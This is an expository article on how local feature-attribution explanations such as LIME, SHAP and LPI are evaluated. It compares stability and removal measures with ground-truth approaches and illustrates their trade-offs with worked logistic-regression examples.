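# Robustness measures and ground-truth measures for judging local explanations

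## Local explanations and the ways of scoring them

A machine-learning model takes in the features of a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction. A local explanation is a list of scores for how much each feature contributed to one prediction. A positive score means that the feature raised the output, a negative score means that it lowered it, and zero means that it made no difference. An explainer is the procedure that produces this list. Explainers exist because many of the most successful models, especially neural networks, are black boxes, which means that their internal workings do not show how much a given feature contributed.

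Other ways to explain a prediction include pointing to similar past cases and giving a rule. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call explanations that score features "attribution" and define the term narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions per feature. They warn against reading the scores causally, because that requires assumptions about how the data arose, and papers rarely state them.

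A global explanation is one list for the whole dataset, while a local explanation divides up the prediction for a single instance. Suppose a model has three features, a, b and c, and its log odds for some class are 3a + 2b + c. (The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the class and the probability of its complement, so 0 is an even chance.) The weights 3, 2 and 1 are a global explanation of this model and stay the same for every instance. Suppose also that the three features average 0, 0 and 4.5 in the dataset, and that one instance has a = 1, b = 2 and c = 5. Its log odds are 12, a probability of about 0.999994, while an instance with average values would have log odds of 4.5, a probability of about 0.989. The weights alone do not settle how to divide up the prediction for this instance. Feature c has the smallest weight and the largest value, but that value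 is barely above average, so it is unclear whether c matters a lot here or hardly at all. Much of the dispute over evaluation is about questions like this.

The invented model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Its three terms add up as log odds but not as probabilities, which is why Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) applied their explainers to log odds in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*.

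### How LIME, SHAP and LPI get their scores

New explainers have appeared quickly. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, cites one study that lists 29 of them. His group's experiments use three, which need only the model's outputs and so work on any kind of model.

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME approximates the black box near the instance with a model simple enough to read. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) sets out the steps. LIME draws artificial instances from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the data, runs the black box on each, and weights each by its closeness to the explained instance. It then fits a linear regression with a penalty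 on large coefficients and uses the coefficients as the scores. The sampling does not depend on where the explained instance lies, so only the weighting makes the explanation local.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, picture the features entering a room in random order. Each arrival changes the expected prediction given the features already in the room, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes across all possible orders. The number of orders grows from six for three features to more than two quintillion for twenty, so Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values with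 a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, but with weights set by theory. It also assumes that the features are independent.

Shapley values add up exactly to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) calls this property by its usual name, local accuracy, and treats it as a difference between SHAP and the original LIME. Akhavan Rahnama attributes it to both explainers, which seems to overstate what LIME does, since its regression only has to approximate the prediction. Despite its name, local accuracy doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are right, because they can have the correct total and still divide it wrongly among the features.

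Local Permutation Importance (LPI) is the crudest of the three. It replaces one feature's value with the value from another row of the data, records the change in the output, and averages that change over the rows to get the feature's score. Casalicchio and colleagues, who devised it, measured the change in the model's error, which requires knowing the correct answer for the instance. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues instead averaged the change in log odds, which does not. Casalicchio and colleagues distinguish a feature's "effect" on the output from its "importance" to the model's performance, since a feature that pushes the model firmly toward a wrong prediction has a large effect but does not improve performance. LPI scores need not add up to the prediction. The 2021 formula also subtracts the old output from the new one, so a feature that raised the output gets a negative score. This does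 not affect the preprint's rank comparisons, which ignore signs.

### Why accuracy is hard to measure

Explainers often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks, in which the median Spearman rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (This measure runs from -1, when two lists put the features in opposite orders, to 1, when the orders are the same.) If each prediction has one right explanation, many of those explanations were wrong, but Sarpong and Commey doubt that each prediction does. They think that asking which of two explainers is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical assumptions one prefers.

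If there is a right answer, the obvious way to test an explanation's accuracy is to compare its scores with the contributions the model actually used. Akhavan Rahnama points out that this is contradictory for a black box, because if we could extract those contributions, the model would not be a black box and we would not need an explainer.

Global explanations are easier to check than local ones. One can delete a feature from the entire dataset, retrain the model, and see whether the loss in predictive accuracy matches the feature's score in the explanation. This experiment is imperfect but controlled. It doesn't work for local explanations, because the important features differ between instances and there is no single column to delete. Another old test compares the predictive accuracy of a black box with that of a set of rules meant to replace it. This doesn't work for local explanations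 either, because the small model inside an explainer like LIME learns from different data and different labels than the black box did.

*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) assumes that true explanations are unavailable and reports that researchers instead measure properties a good explanation ought to have. In the experiments in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), the type of model further limited which measures could be used. For logistic regression, the experimenters could treat the model's coefficients as the truth and compare explanations with them on six metrics, which disagreed noticeably with one another. None of the six could be used for neural networks. The remaining measures were two scores based on changing the input, and AXE, the paper's own proposal, which tests how well the top-ranked features predict the model's output.

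### Five kinds of evaluation

There is no known correct explanation to compare a local explanation against, so every method of scoring one relies on an assumption instead. Akhavan Rahnama sorts the existing methods into five categories based on these assumptions.

Robustness measures test an explanation by disturbing the input, and they come in two sorts. A removal measure replaces features with a baseline value, often the feature's average in the data, and records how much the model's output changes. The assumption is that replacing the features an explanation ranks highest should change the output a lot, while replacing the lowest-ranked ones should barely change it. A stability measure adds a little noise to the instance and compares the explanations before and after, on the assumption that a small change in the input should produce only a small change in the explanation. Both sorts apply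 to any model and any dataset, which is probably a large part of why they are popular. Akhavan Rahnama calls them indirect because neither compares an explanation with the true contributions it is supposed to match.

The next two categories do make that comparison, using different sources of ground truth, which here means feature contributions known independently of the explainer. With synthetic data, researchers write the rule that generates the labels, so they know in advance how much each feature counts in it. They train a black box on the data and check the explanations against the rule, assuming that an accurate explanation will match the importance built into the data. With interpretable models, the data need not be synthetic. Researchers train a model simple enough to read, such as a logistic regression, take the feature contributions from its formula, and run the explainer on it as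 though it were a black box. They assume that a good explainer will roughly recover those contributions.

Model randomization scrambles a trained model's weights and assumes that accurate explanations will then look very different. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a variant that scrambles the training labels instead. Human-grounded evaluation assumes that an accurate explanation lets people predict the model's output, or resembles the reasons that people themselves would give.

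### The oracle and the blame problem

A robustness measure evaluates an explanation of a model using that same model's outputs on altered inputs. Akhavan Rahnama calls the model an oracle when it is used this way. But the altered inputs are often off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and a model's outputs on such inputs can be confident and wrong.

That leads to what he calls the blame problem. When an explanation scores badly, it may be impossible to tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault.

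Akhavan Rahnama's main illustration is a photograph of an indigo bunting that a neural network has labeled correctly. Suppose LIME correctly gives high scores to the patches that show the bird's body. A removal measure blanks out those patches and runs the network again, and the network still returns a kind of bird. Under this measure, LIME has failed, because removing the supposedly important patches should have made a large difference. Akhavan Rahnama instead blames the network for being a poor oracle.

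The example depends heavily on the assumption that LIME's explanation is right. The experiment doesn't rule out that the network recognizes birds just as well from the rest of the picture. If so, the body was less important than LIME's explanation indicated, and the bad score was fair. The example still shows a blame problem, arguably more clearly than the case Akhavan Rahnama describes, because the same bad score could come from a good explainer with an erratic model or a bad explainer with a sound one.

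He finds the problem in four of his five categories, and not all four involve an oracle. Stability measures have it when the instance lies close to a boundary between two classes, because the model's output changes steeply there and explanations may change with it even if the explainer is working correctly. With synthetic data, the trained model may have learned a different rule from the one that generated the labels, and an explanation that describes the model correctly will then look wrong. A randomized network may keep more of its ability than the experimenters intended. With human judges, an explanation may score poorly because the judges misunderstand the task or because the model solves it by a different logic from theirs.

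He argues that only ground truth from interpretable models avoids these problems, because the contributions come from the model being explained and nobody has altered either the model or the input. He calls this the most principled approach, but he is not a neutral judge, since he and his co-authors had proposed it two years earlier. He acknowledges that nobody needs LIME to read a logistic regression, and that an explainer that does well on one may still fail on a neural network. He ends by calling evaluation an open problem.

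### What "robustness" means

The literature uses its main terms inconsistently, especially "robustness". The 2021 preprint by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues first uses "ablation" for removing features and recording the change in the output, and "robustness" for adding noise and comparing explanations. A few pages later, where it defines the measures for its own experiments, it includes the removal scores under "robustness" too. The 2023 taxonomy formally adopts this wider sense, and the group's 2024 journal article keeps it.

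Other papers use "robustness" to mean only stability. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* defines robustness metrics as those that measure the stability and consistency of explanations when inputs vary, and lists faithfulness separately. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) also treats faithfulness, robustness and complexity as three properties. So a finding that the most robust explanations are not the most accurate may concern removing features in one paper and adding noise in another. The terms "removal measure" and "stability measure" avoid this confusion, and "robustness measure" can then cover both.

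"Faithfulness" has a similar problem. In *Bridging the Gap in XAI* it means how well an explanation reflects how the model decides, which is the same as accuracy. The word also appears in the title of Akhavan Rahnama's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Local Feature Attribution Explanations*. But some researchers call particular removal scores "faithfulness", so a paper can report high "faithfulness" without having compared anything with a true contribution.

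The term "ground truth" has more than one meaning. In most of machine learning it means the correct class labels of the data, which are not used to judge an explanation's accuracy. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) uses it for annotations that people have supplied or that researchers have inferred from some proxy. An annotator's outline of the bird in a photograph records where the bird is, but it doesn't show whether the network used that part of the image.

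## The case for stability under small changes of the input

Stability measures assume that similar inputs should get similar explanations. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two reasons for this assumption. First, an explanation should hold in the neighborhood of an instance, not just at a single point, so it should stay roughly constant there. Second, people may want to use an explanation as a simple substitute for the model to make predictions near the instance, which only works if the explanation still holds when the input changes slightly.

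Their 2018 experiments found that popular explainers often failed this test. In one, they searched for the tiny alteration to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would change its explanation most. A person could hardly tell the two pictures apart, and the neural network's probability for the breed only changed from 0.7308 to 0.7307. But the saliency map, which scores each pixel by how strongly the output responds to it, looked very different. Although this was a worst case, ordinary random noise on images of handwritten digits also changed the explanations a lot, especially LIME's, while barely changing the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou had already used such a search as an attack in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), looking for small changes that distort the explanation without changing the prediction.

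*A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) gives the example of a person who has been turned down for credit and wants to know what to change. If the explanation attributes the rejection to income, but would attribute it to age after a rounding difference in the application, it's hard to tell what the person should do with it. The survey also mentions people who use explanations to judge whether a model will generalize. According to Akhavan Rahnama's summary, Hancox-Li (2020) makes the related argument that robustness analysis helps find explanations that generalize to real-world problems.

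The argument is strongest when the explanation is much more erratic than the model. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, support it with a measure they call infidelity. They treat the explanation's scores as rates of change, use them to predict how the output will respond to a disturbance of the input, and average the squared error over many disturbances. They show that if an explanation is far more sensitive than the model around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. Infidelity is itself a robustness measure and uses no known contributions, so the result only links one indirect measure to another. Still, it gives a reason to distrust an explanation that changes sharply where the model is smooth.

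### Measuring the change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure is the local Lipschitz constant. For every input x′ within a small distance ε of the instance x, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and keep the largest ratio:

L(x) = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here g(x) is the explanation for x, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A value of 0 means the explanation doesn't change near x.

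Nobody can check every x′, so the search was limited to 200 tries for most explainers and 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. A limited search can only underestimate the maximum, so having fewer tries gave LIME and SHAP a slight advantage. Explainers of their kind still came out less stable than those that use the model's gradients. For categorical data, where adding a little noise to a value makes no sense, the search covered only real instances that lie close together.

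Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use f for the explainer, although most papers use it for the model. That may be why the Lipschitz formula in the 2021 preprint by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues has the model's output where the explanation belongs. Taken literally, that formula measures how steeply the model's output changes and gives every explainer the same score. Akhavan Rahnama's 2023 paper has the explanation in the right place, but both it and the 2018 original have "arg max" in the formula, which would return the neighbor that maximizes the ratio instead of the ratio itself.

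Yeh and colleagues drop the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius r:

SENSmax(x) = max ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖, for ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation within radius r of the input, can't exceed r times the Lipschitz constant over the same radius. One reason to prefer it is that the Lipschitz constant can be infinite for gradient explanations of common neural networks, whose slope jumps from one value to another. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores are bounded, and it can be estimated by random sampling. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) examined it alongside average sensitivity, which takes the mean change over the sampled inputs, so a single input with a large change counts for less.

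None of these scales has a threshold for what counts as stable enough. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge this and only compare explainers with one another. Akhavan Rahnama lists the missing threshold among his objections.

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, compare explanations for inputs that differ by much more than a small change. Their Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between SHAP explanations for pairs of inputs with the same label, such as two positive film reviews. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.) Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had limited their measure to nearby inputs because there is no reason to expect distant inputs to share an explanation. A low Explanation Stability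 Score might only mean that people like films for different reasons.

### Perfect stability without accuracy

A good stability score can't be evidence of accuracy on its own. A program that returns the same scores for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible values, even if the scores are wrong. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure, max-sensitivity. In a test by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, even random noise in place of explanations scored about 0.01, where 0 is perfect.

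Stability measures can also give different scores to explanations that are both correct. The logistic regression introduced earlier has log odds of 3a + 2b + c, and two correct explanations follow directly from this formula. One is the weights, (3, 2, 1). The other is weight times value, which gives (3, 4, 5) for the instance a = 1, b = 2, c = 5. The weights never change, so their Lipschitz constant is 0. Raising a by 0.1 raises the first weight-times-value score by 0.3, and the Lipschitz constant of that explanation is 3. Weight times value scores worse because it depends on the instance, but people usually want a local explanation to do that.

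Even the Lipschitz constant of 3 depends partly on the choice of units. If we measure feature a in units a tenth the size, its value becomes 10 and its weight becomes 0.3. Its contribution is still 3, but the Lipschitz constant falls to 2, because b is now the feature whose score changes fastest.

### Steep models need unstable explanations

An accurate explanation can also be unstable. For example, suppose a model has a single feature x and outputs the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)). This logistic curve rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at x = 0, where it gets steeper as k grows. Suppose also that the explanation is the exact slope of the curve at the instance, the one-feature version of a gradient explanation.

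The slope is k·p(1 − p), and it changes at a rate of k²·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). The size of this rate is the local Lipschitz constant for a very small neighborhood. Setting the rate's derivative with respect to p to zero gives 6p² − 6p + 1 = 0, so its size peaks at p ≈ 0.21 and p ≈ 0.79, where it equals k²/(6√3). That is about 0.096 for k = 1 and 9.6 for k = 10. Making the model ten times steeper therefore makes a perfectly accurate explanation a hundred times less stable, and its stability score can improve only if the explanation becomes less accurate.

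This mathematics underlies Akhavan Rahnama's case of an instance near the decision boundary. He treats the problem as a fault of the model, which he says does not satisfy the Lipschitz condition around the instance. Calling steepness in general a fault seems too strong, since a sharp boundary may fit the data best, and the logistic curve does satisfy a Lipschitz condition, with a constant of k/4.

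The explanation is most unstable a little to either side of the boundary. On the boundary itself, where p = 0.5, the slope is at its peak and barely changes with small changes in x. With k = 10, it falls from 2.5 at the boundary to 1.67 at x = 0.13. Comparing only inputs that get the same predicted class, as researchers often do, doesn't remove the problem, because this whole drop happens on one side of the boundary.

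Stability is even harder to justify for models whose behavior changes abruptly. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that first splits on the second feature. Two inputs are identical except that this feature is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other, so the tree sends them down different branches, where it may use totally different features. A correct explainer must give them different explanations. *ExSum* concludes that robustness "generally conflicts with correctness", but acknowledges that people find it easier to understand a model whose explanations vary slowly.

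*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) presents theoretical results implying that locally smooth models lend themselves to locally stable explanations. A stability score therefore partly measures the model, so comparing the scores of explainers run on different models can be misleading.

### Explanations more stable than the model

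Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't, and answer that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs an exact trace from outputs back to inputs, including the erratic parts. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the aspects that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. This is reasonable, but the more stable explanation loses some accuracy, if accuracy means matching the contributions the model really used.

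Smoothing methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over many noisy copies of the input, produce explanations of this kind. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most the model's largest gradient divided by twice the standard deviation of the noise. The logistic curve with k = 10 has a largest slope of 2.5, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the explanation's fastest rate of change from 9.6 to at most 1.25. But the smoothed explanation then describes a wide region and is badly wrong about the instance. At the boundary, it gives a slope of only about 0.39, when the true slope is 2.5.

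A smaller amount of smoothing can improve both stability and fidelity, though. In Yeh and colleagues' 2019 experiments on handwritten digits, SmoothGrad cut the max-sensitivity of gradient explanations from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Their theorem guarantees both improvements only under certain conditions, which are easiest to meet when the explanation varies much more than the model does. Sarpong and Commey take the result to mean that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed. They argue that the real tension is between fidelity at the instance and fidelity averaged over its neighborhood, as the logistic example shows.

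### Allowing for the model and the data

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, change the measure instead of the explanation. They argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behavior varies, so a fair measure has to take that behavior into account. All their relative stability measures start from the percentage change in the explanation and take the worst case over nearby inputs with the same predicted class:

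- Relative input stability divides by the percentage change in the input.
- Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in the network's internal activations.
- Relative output stability divides by the change in the logits, the model's raw scores before it converts them to a prediction. For logistic regression these are the log odds.

Higher values mean less stability, and a small constant keeps the denominator from reaching zero. The version with internal activations is useful because a model can make the same prediction for two inputs through different internal computations. In a small network that Agarwal and colleagues trained, some perturbed inputs kept their predicted class while their internal activations became similar to those of the other class.

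On the logistic curve, relative output stability removes the penalty for steepness. The slope's relative rate of change is k(1 − 2p), and the log odds change at a rate of k, so the k cancels and the ratio never exceeds 1, however steep the curve is. Relative input stability similarly removes the effect of a feature's units when its score is weight times value. A 10% change in the value changes the score by 10%, so the ratio is 1 in any units.

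The constant explainer still gets a perfect 0 on all three measures. Relative output stability also has its own weakness, which appears in the logistic regression with three features. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.15 leaves the log odds at 12, because the two changes of 0.3 cancel. Weight times value correctly changes from (3, 4, 5) to (3.3, 3.7, 5). But because the output hasn't changed, the denominator contains only the small constant, and the correct explanation looks extremely unstable.

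Another reply is to disturb the input differently. Random noise can create off-distribution inputs, where an explanation may be unstable only because the model is erratic. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) sort validation data into clusters of about ten instances and move the explained instance a short way toward the center of a neighboring cluster, so that it stays close to real data. They discard the result if the predicted class changes, and otherwise compute the rank correlation between the old and new explanations. The stability score is the average correlation over at least a hundred such disturbances. On a dataset about personal income, this method gave higher scores than random noise did.

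Higher scores are not necessarily better, and Vascotto and colleagues had no ground truth to check them against. They trained three neural networks on each dataset and tested whether the scores could separate the instances on which the networks agreed from those on which they disagreed. They measured this by the area under a curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the explainer they recommend, disturbances close to the data separated the instances better than random noise did on five of the seven datasets where the networks ever disagreed. Random noise did better on the income data, 0.83 against 0.70, and both were slightly worse than guessing on a wine dataset. Disagreement between networks is also weak evidence about explanations, since an explainer can be accurate on an instance that is hard to classify. Staying close to the data doesn't help when real instances lie where the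 model's output changes sharply.

### Repeated runs on the same input

LIME and SHAP rely on random sampling, so they can return different scores for the same instance when run twice. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (August 2026) measure this instability without changing the input. They run an explainer 50 times on one instance and estimate the distribution of each feature's scores. Then they compute the distance between the distributions of features next to each other in the ranking, which is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if the top k features are all at least a chosen distance apart, so a reader can rely on the first k places in the ranking.

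In their tests on random forests, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for all 50 instances in two of the four datasets, and for 96% and 74% of the instances in the other two. In the two datasets where SHAP did best, its scores were nearly identical from run to run.

Because the input never changes, this measure doesn't penalize an explanation for changing between inputs where the model is steep. But it can't detect a consistent mistake, so an explainer that returned the scores 3, 2 and 1 for every instance would get a perfect result. An accurate explainer can also do badly, because if two features contribute almost equally, even slight sampling noise makes their scores overlap. Conti and colleagues show mathematically that, for scores normally distributed around the true values, the measured distance shrinks to zero as the gap between two true contributions does.

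## The case for removing features and querying the model

Stability tests measure only changes in the explanation, so they can't show whether its scores are right. Removal measures compare the explanation with the model. If a feature contributed to a prediction, replacing its value should change the output, and anyone who can run the model can check whether it does.

The main strength of this approach is that it tests the model being explained, whatever kind of model that is. It can also catch explanations that merely look sensible, because it doesn't reward them for matching human annotations. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) warn in *F-Fidelity* that such annotations may not reflect how a model decides. Some researchers go further and treat the measured effect of removing features as ground truth.

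### Deletion, preservation and related measures

Deletion takes the K features that an explanation ranks highest, replaces their values with baseline values, and records how much the output changes:

Deletion = |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here f is the model's output, x is the instance and x′ is the altered instance. Preservation keeps the top K features and replaces the rest. A good explanation should have a large deletion score and a small preservation score.

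The logistic regression from the earlier sections has log odds of 3a + 2b + c, and the averages of a, b and c are 0, 0 and 4.5. The instance a = 1, b = 2, c = 5 has log odds of 12. Replacing a with its average lowers the log odds by 3, replacing b with its average lowers them by 4, and replacing c with its average lowers them by 0.5.

With K = 1, an explanation therefore gets the best deletion score if it ranks b first. The weights, (3, 2, 1), rank a first and score 3, while weight times value, (3, 4, 5), ranks c first and scores 0.5. Preservation gives the same order, because keeping only b changes the log odds by 3.5, keeping only a changes them by 4.5, and keeping only c changes them by 7. Both explanations follow correctly from the model's formula, so the low score for weight times value doesn't indicate a mistake. The removal effects equal each weight times the feature's distance from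 its average, which is only one definition of the true contributions.

Akhavan Rahnama's formula for deletion also divides the change in the output by the distance between x and x′. That distance is 1 for a, 2 for b and 0.5 for c, so the scores become 3, 2 and 1. These scores equal the model's weights, and feature a now ranks first.

Several other measures use the same idea:

- The prediction gap on important features, from a benchmark called OpenXAI, adds random noise to the top K features and averages the absolute change in the output over many draws. The prediction gap on unimportant features does the same to the remaining features.
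- Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the words that an explanation selects from a text. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything except those words. Lower is better, so a low sufficiency score confusingly means that the selected words were sufficient.
- Yeh and colleagues' infidelity has the formula E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²], where φ is the list of scores and I is a random disturbance. The term φ·I, which multiplies each score by the disturbance to its feature and adds up the results, is the predicted change in the output. Lower is better.

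These measures can disagree about which explanation is better. On the log odds, the weights have a perfect infidelity of 0. The removal effects, (3, 4, 0.5), do worse. Replacing b with its average moves b by 2, so its score of 4 predicts a change of 8, but the real change is 4. The removal effects get the better deletion score, though, because they rank b first. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

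*c-Eval* (2019) describes a measure related to preservation. It holds the explanation's features fixed and finds the smallest change to the other features that alters the predicted class. If the explanation contains the important features, that change should be large. For the logistic regression, the size of the change is the distance to the decision boundary when only the other features can vary. Fixing a gives 12/√5, or about 5.37, while fixing b gives 3.79 and fixing c gives 3.33, so this measure also ranks a first.

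### Inputs unlike the training data

The most serious objection is that removing features creates inputs unlike the data the model was trained on. The model can behave differently on these inputs than on real ones, so a change in its output may not show what the removed features contributed to the original prediction.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used a neural network that classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average color, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. But networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen pictures like these.

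Akhavan Rahnama's photograph of an indigo bunting is meant to show the opposite error, where the output changes too little because the network is a faulty oracle. But whether it shows this depends largely on which bird the network predicts after the tester blanks out the body. Deletion tracks the output for the class being explained, here indigo bunting, and ImageNet has many bird classes. If the network switched to another species, the score for indigo bunting probably fell, and LIME may have passed the test.

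If the network still predicted an indigo bunting, a few more queries would help show whether the oracle was faulty or the rest of the photograph was enough on its own. The tester could keep the body and blank out everything else. If the network still predicted the right species, the body and its surroundings would each be sufficient, and LIME's explanation should get a good sufficiency score alongside its poor comprehensiveness score. If the network confidently predicted an indigo bunting even from a blank picture, the oracle would be at fault. The example therefore seems a better argument against relying on deletion alone than against removal measures in general.

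Another reply is to avoid altered inputs. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines sufficiency using only instances that occur in practice. Suppose a model labels a picture as savannah and the explanation is that the picture contains a zebra. The explanation's sufficiency is the probability that another picture containing a zebra gets the same label.

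The result of this version also depends on which pictures the tester samples. Dasgupta and colleagues note that if an explanation of an animal recognizer ignores marsupials, it might be adequate for North America but not for Australia. The definition also requires a way to decide whether an explanation applies to another instance, which is easy for "contains a zebra" but unclear for a list of scores from LIME or SHAP. For those explainers, they instead analyze whether instances with identical explanations get identical predictions.

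### What to put in a feature's place

Every removal measure needs something to put in place of the removed values, and the choice can decide the result. In the logistic regression, replacing the features with 0 instead of their averages gives changes of 3, 4 and 5, which moves c from last place to first. With the choices described so far, each of the three features can come out on top:

| Procedure | a | b | c |
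|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with the average and record the change in log odds | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| The same, divided by the distance moved | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Replace with 0 and record the change in log odds | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| *c-Eval* with only this feature fixed | 5.37 | 3.79 | 3.33 |

The average is the usual choice for tabular data, but Akhavan Rahnama objects that a feature whose value is average gets a removal effect of zero by default, however heavily the model weights it. The average may also be a value that no real instance has, such as 0.3 for a yes-or-no feature coded as 1 or 0.

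*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares several ways of replacing image pixels and finds that those that remove information most effectively also push images off-distribution fastest. Using a model to fill the gap with plausible content does not avoid this trade-off. The paper also criticizes insertion, a measure that starts from a fully replaced image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Because the starting image is already off-distribution, insertion favors explainers that return the network to familiar-looking input in the fewest steps.

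The best reply is that a contribution is always relative to some alternative, and a baseline value makes that alternative explicit. If we want to know why this instance's log odds differ from those of an average instance, c = 5 matters very little. Replacing c with 0 is more relevant if we want to know how the total of 12 is made up. Both baselines are valid, but a deletion score is hard to interpret without its baseline.

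Shanklin and colleagues make a similar argument about evaluation in general. They think requiring an explanation to represent the model accurately leaves several choices open, and that the explanation's use has to justify those choices. Their example is the notice US lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting justifies some of the bank's choices but leaves others unresolved.

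### How large a change is large enough

Like stability measures, removal measures have no agreed threshold for a good score. Akhavan Rahnama points out that the scores can differ enormously between models trained on the same data, and between datasets for the same kind of model.

The result also depends on whether we measure the output in log odds or probability. Replacing b lowers the log odds by 4, a third of the total, but lowers the probability only from 0.999994 to 0.99966. Replacing all three features still leaves the probability at 0.989. If we measure comprehensiveness as the drop in probability, with these averages as replacements, no explanation of this prediction can score above about 0.011, and a reader might wrongly conclude that every explanation of it is bad.

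This problem is extreme for measures that count only changes of class. One such measure, which Zheng and colleagues call Fid⁺, is the share of correct predictions that the model loses when the tester removes the features in each explanation. In the logistic regression, the predicted class never changes, so this instance contributes zero to Fid⁺ whatever the explanation.

Defenders of removal can reply that they don't need a universal threshold, because they can compare explanations of the same prediction with each other and with a random ranking. With K = 1, the possible deletion scores in the example are 4, 3 and 0.5, so a random choice averages 2.5. The weights do slightly better than chance, and weight times value does much worse.

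The number of features to remove is also arbitrary. With K = 2, the difference between the weights and the removal effects disappears, because both select a and b and score 7. One common solution is to remove features in L steps and average the drop in the output across the steps, as *H-Sets* (2026) does for image classifiers. Zheng and colleagues instead try to recover the right number from the scores. They assume that the features fall into distinct tiers of influence and that an explainer based on Shapley values ranks them correctly. Under these assumptions, they prove that their measure rises until the explanation includes the whole top tier and falls once the explanation is large enough. The assumptions are demanding, since the measure is meant to test whether the ranking is correct.

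### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues responded to the off-distribution problem with ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. They used an explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image, and replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average color. Then they trained new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. A better explainer should cause a steeper fall in accuracy.

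"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 explainers on three image datasets, training five networks for each setting. Plain gradients and two well-known refinements did no better than a random ranking or an edge-finding filter that ignores the model. SmoothGrad also did no better than random. Two of its variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

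Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the score now comes from different networks than the one the explainer described. Akhavan Rahnama regards this as another instance of the blame problem. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels didn't matter or other pixels contain the same information.

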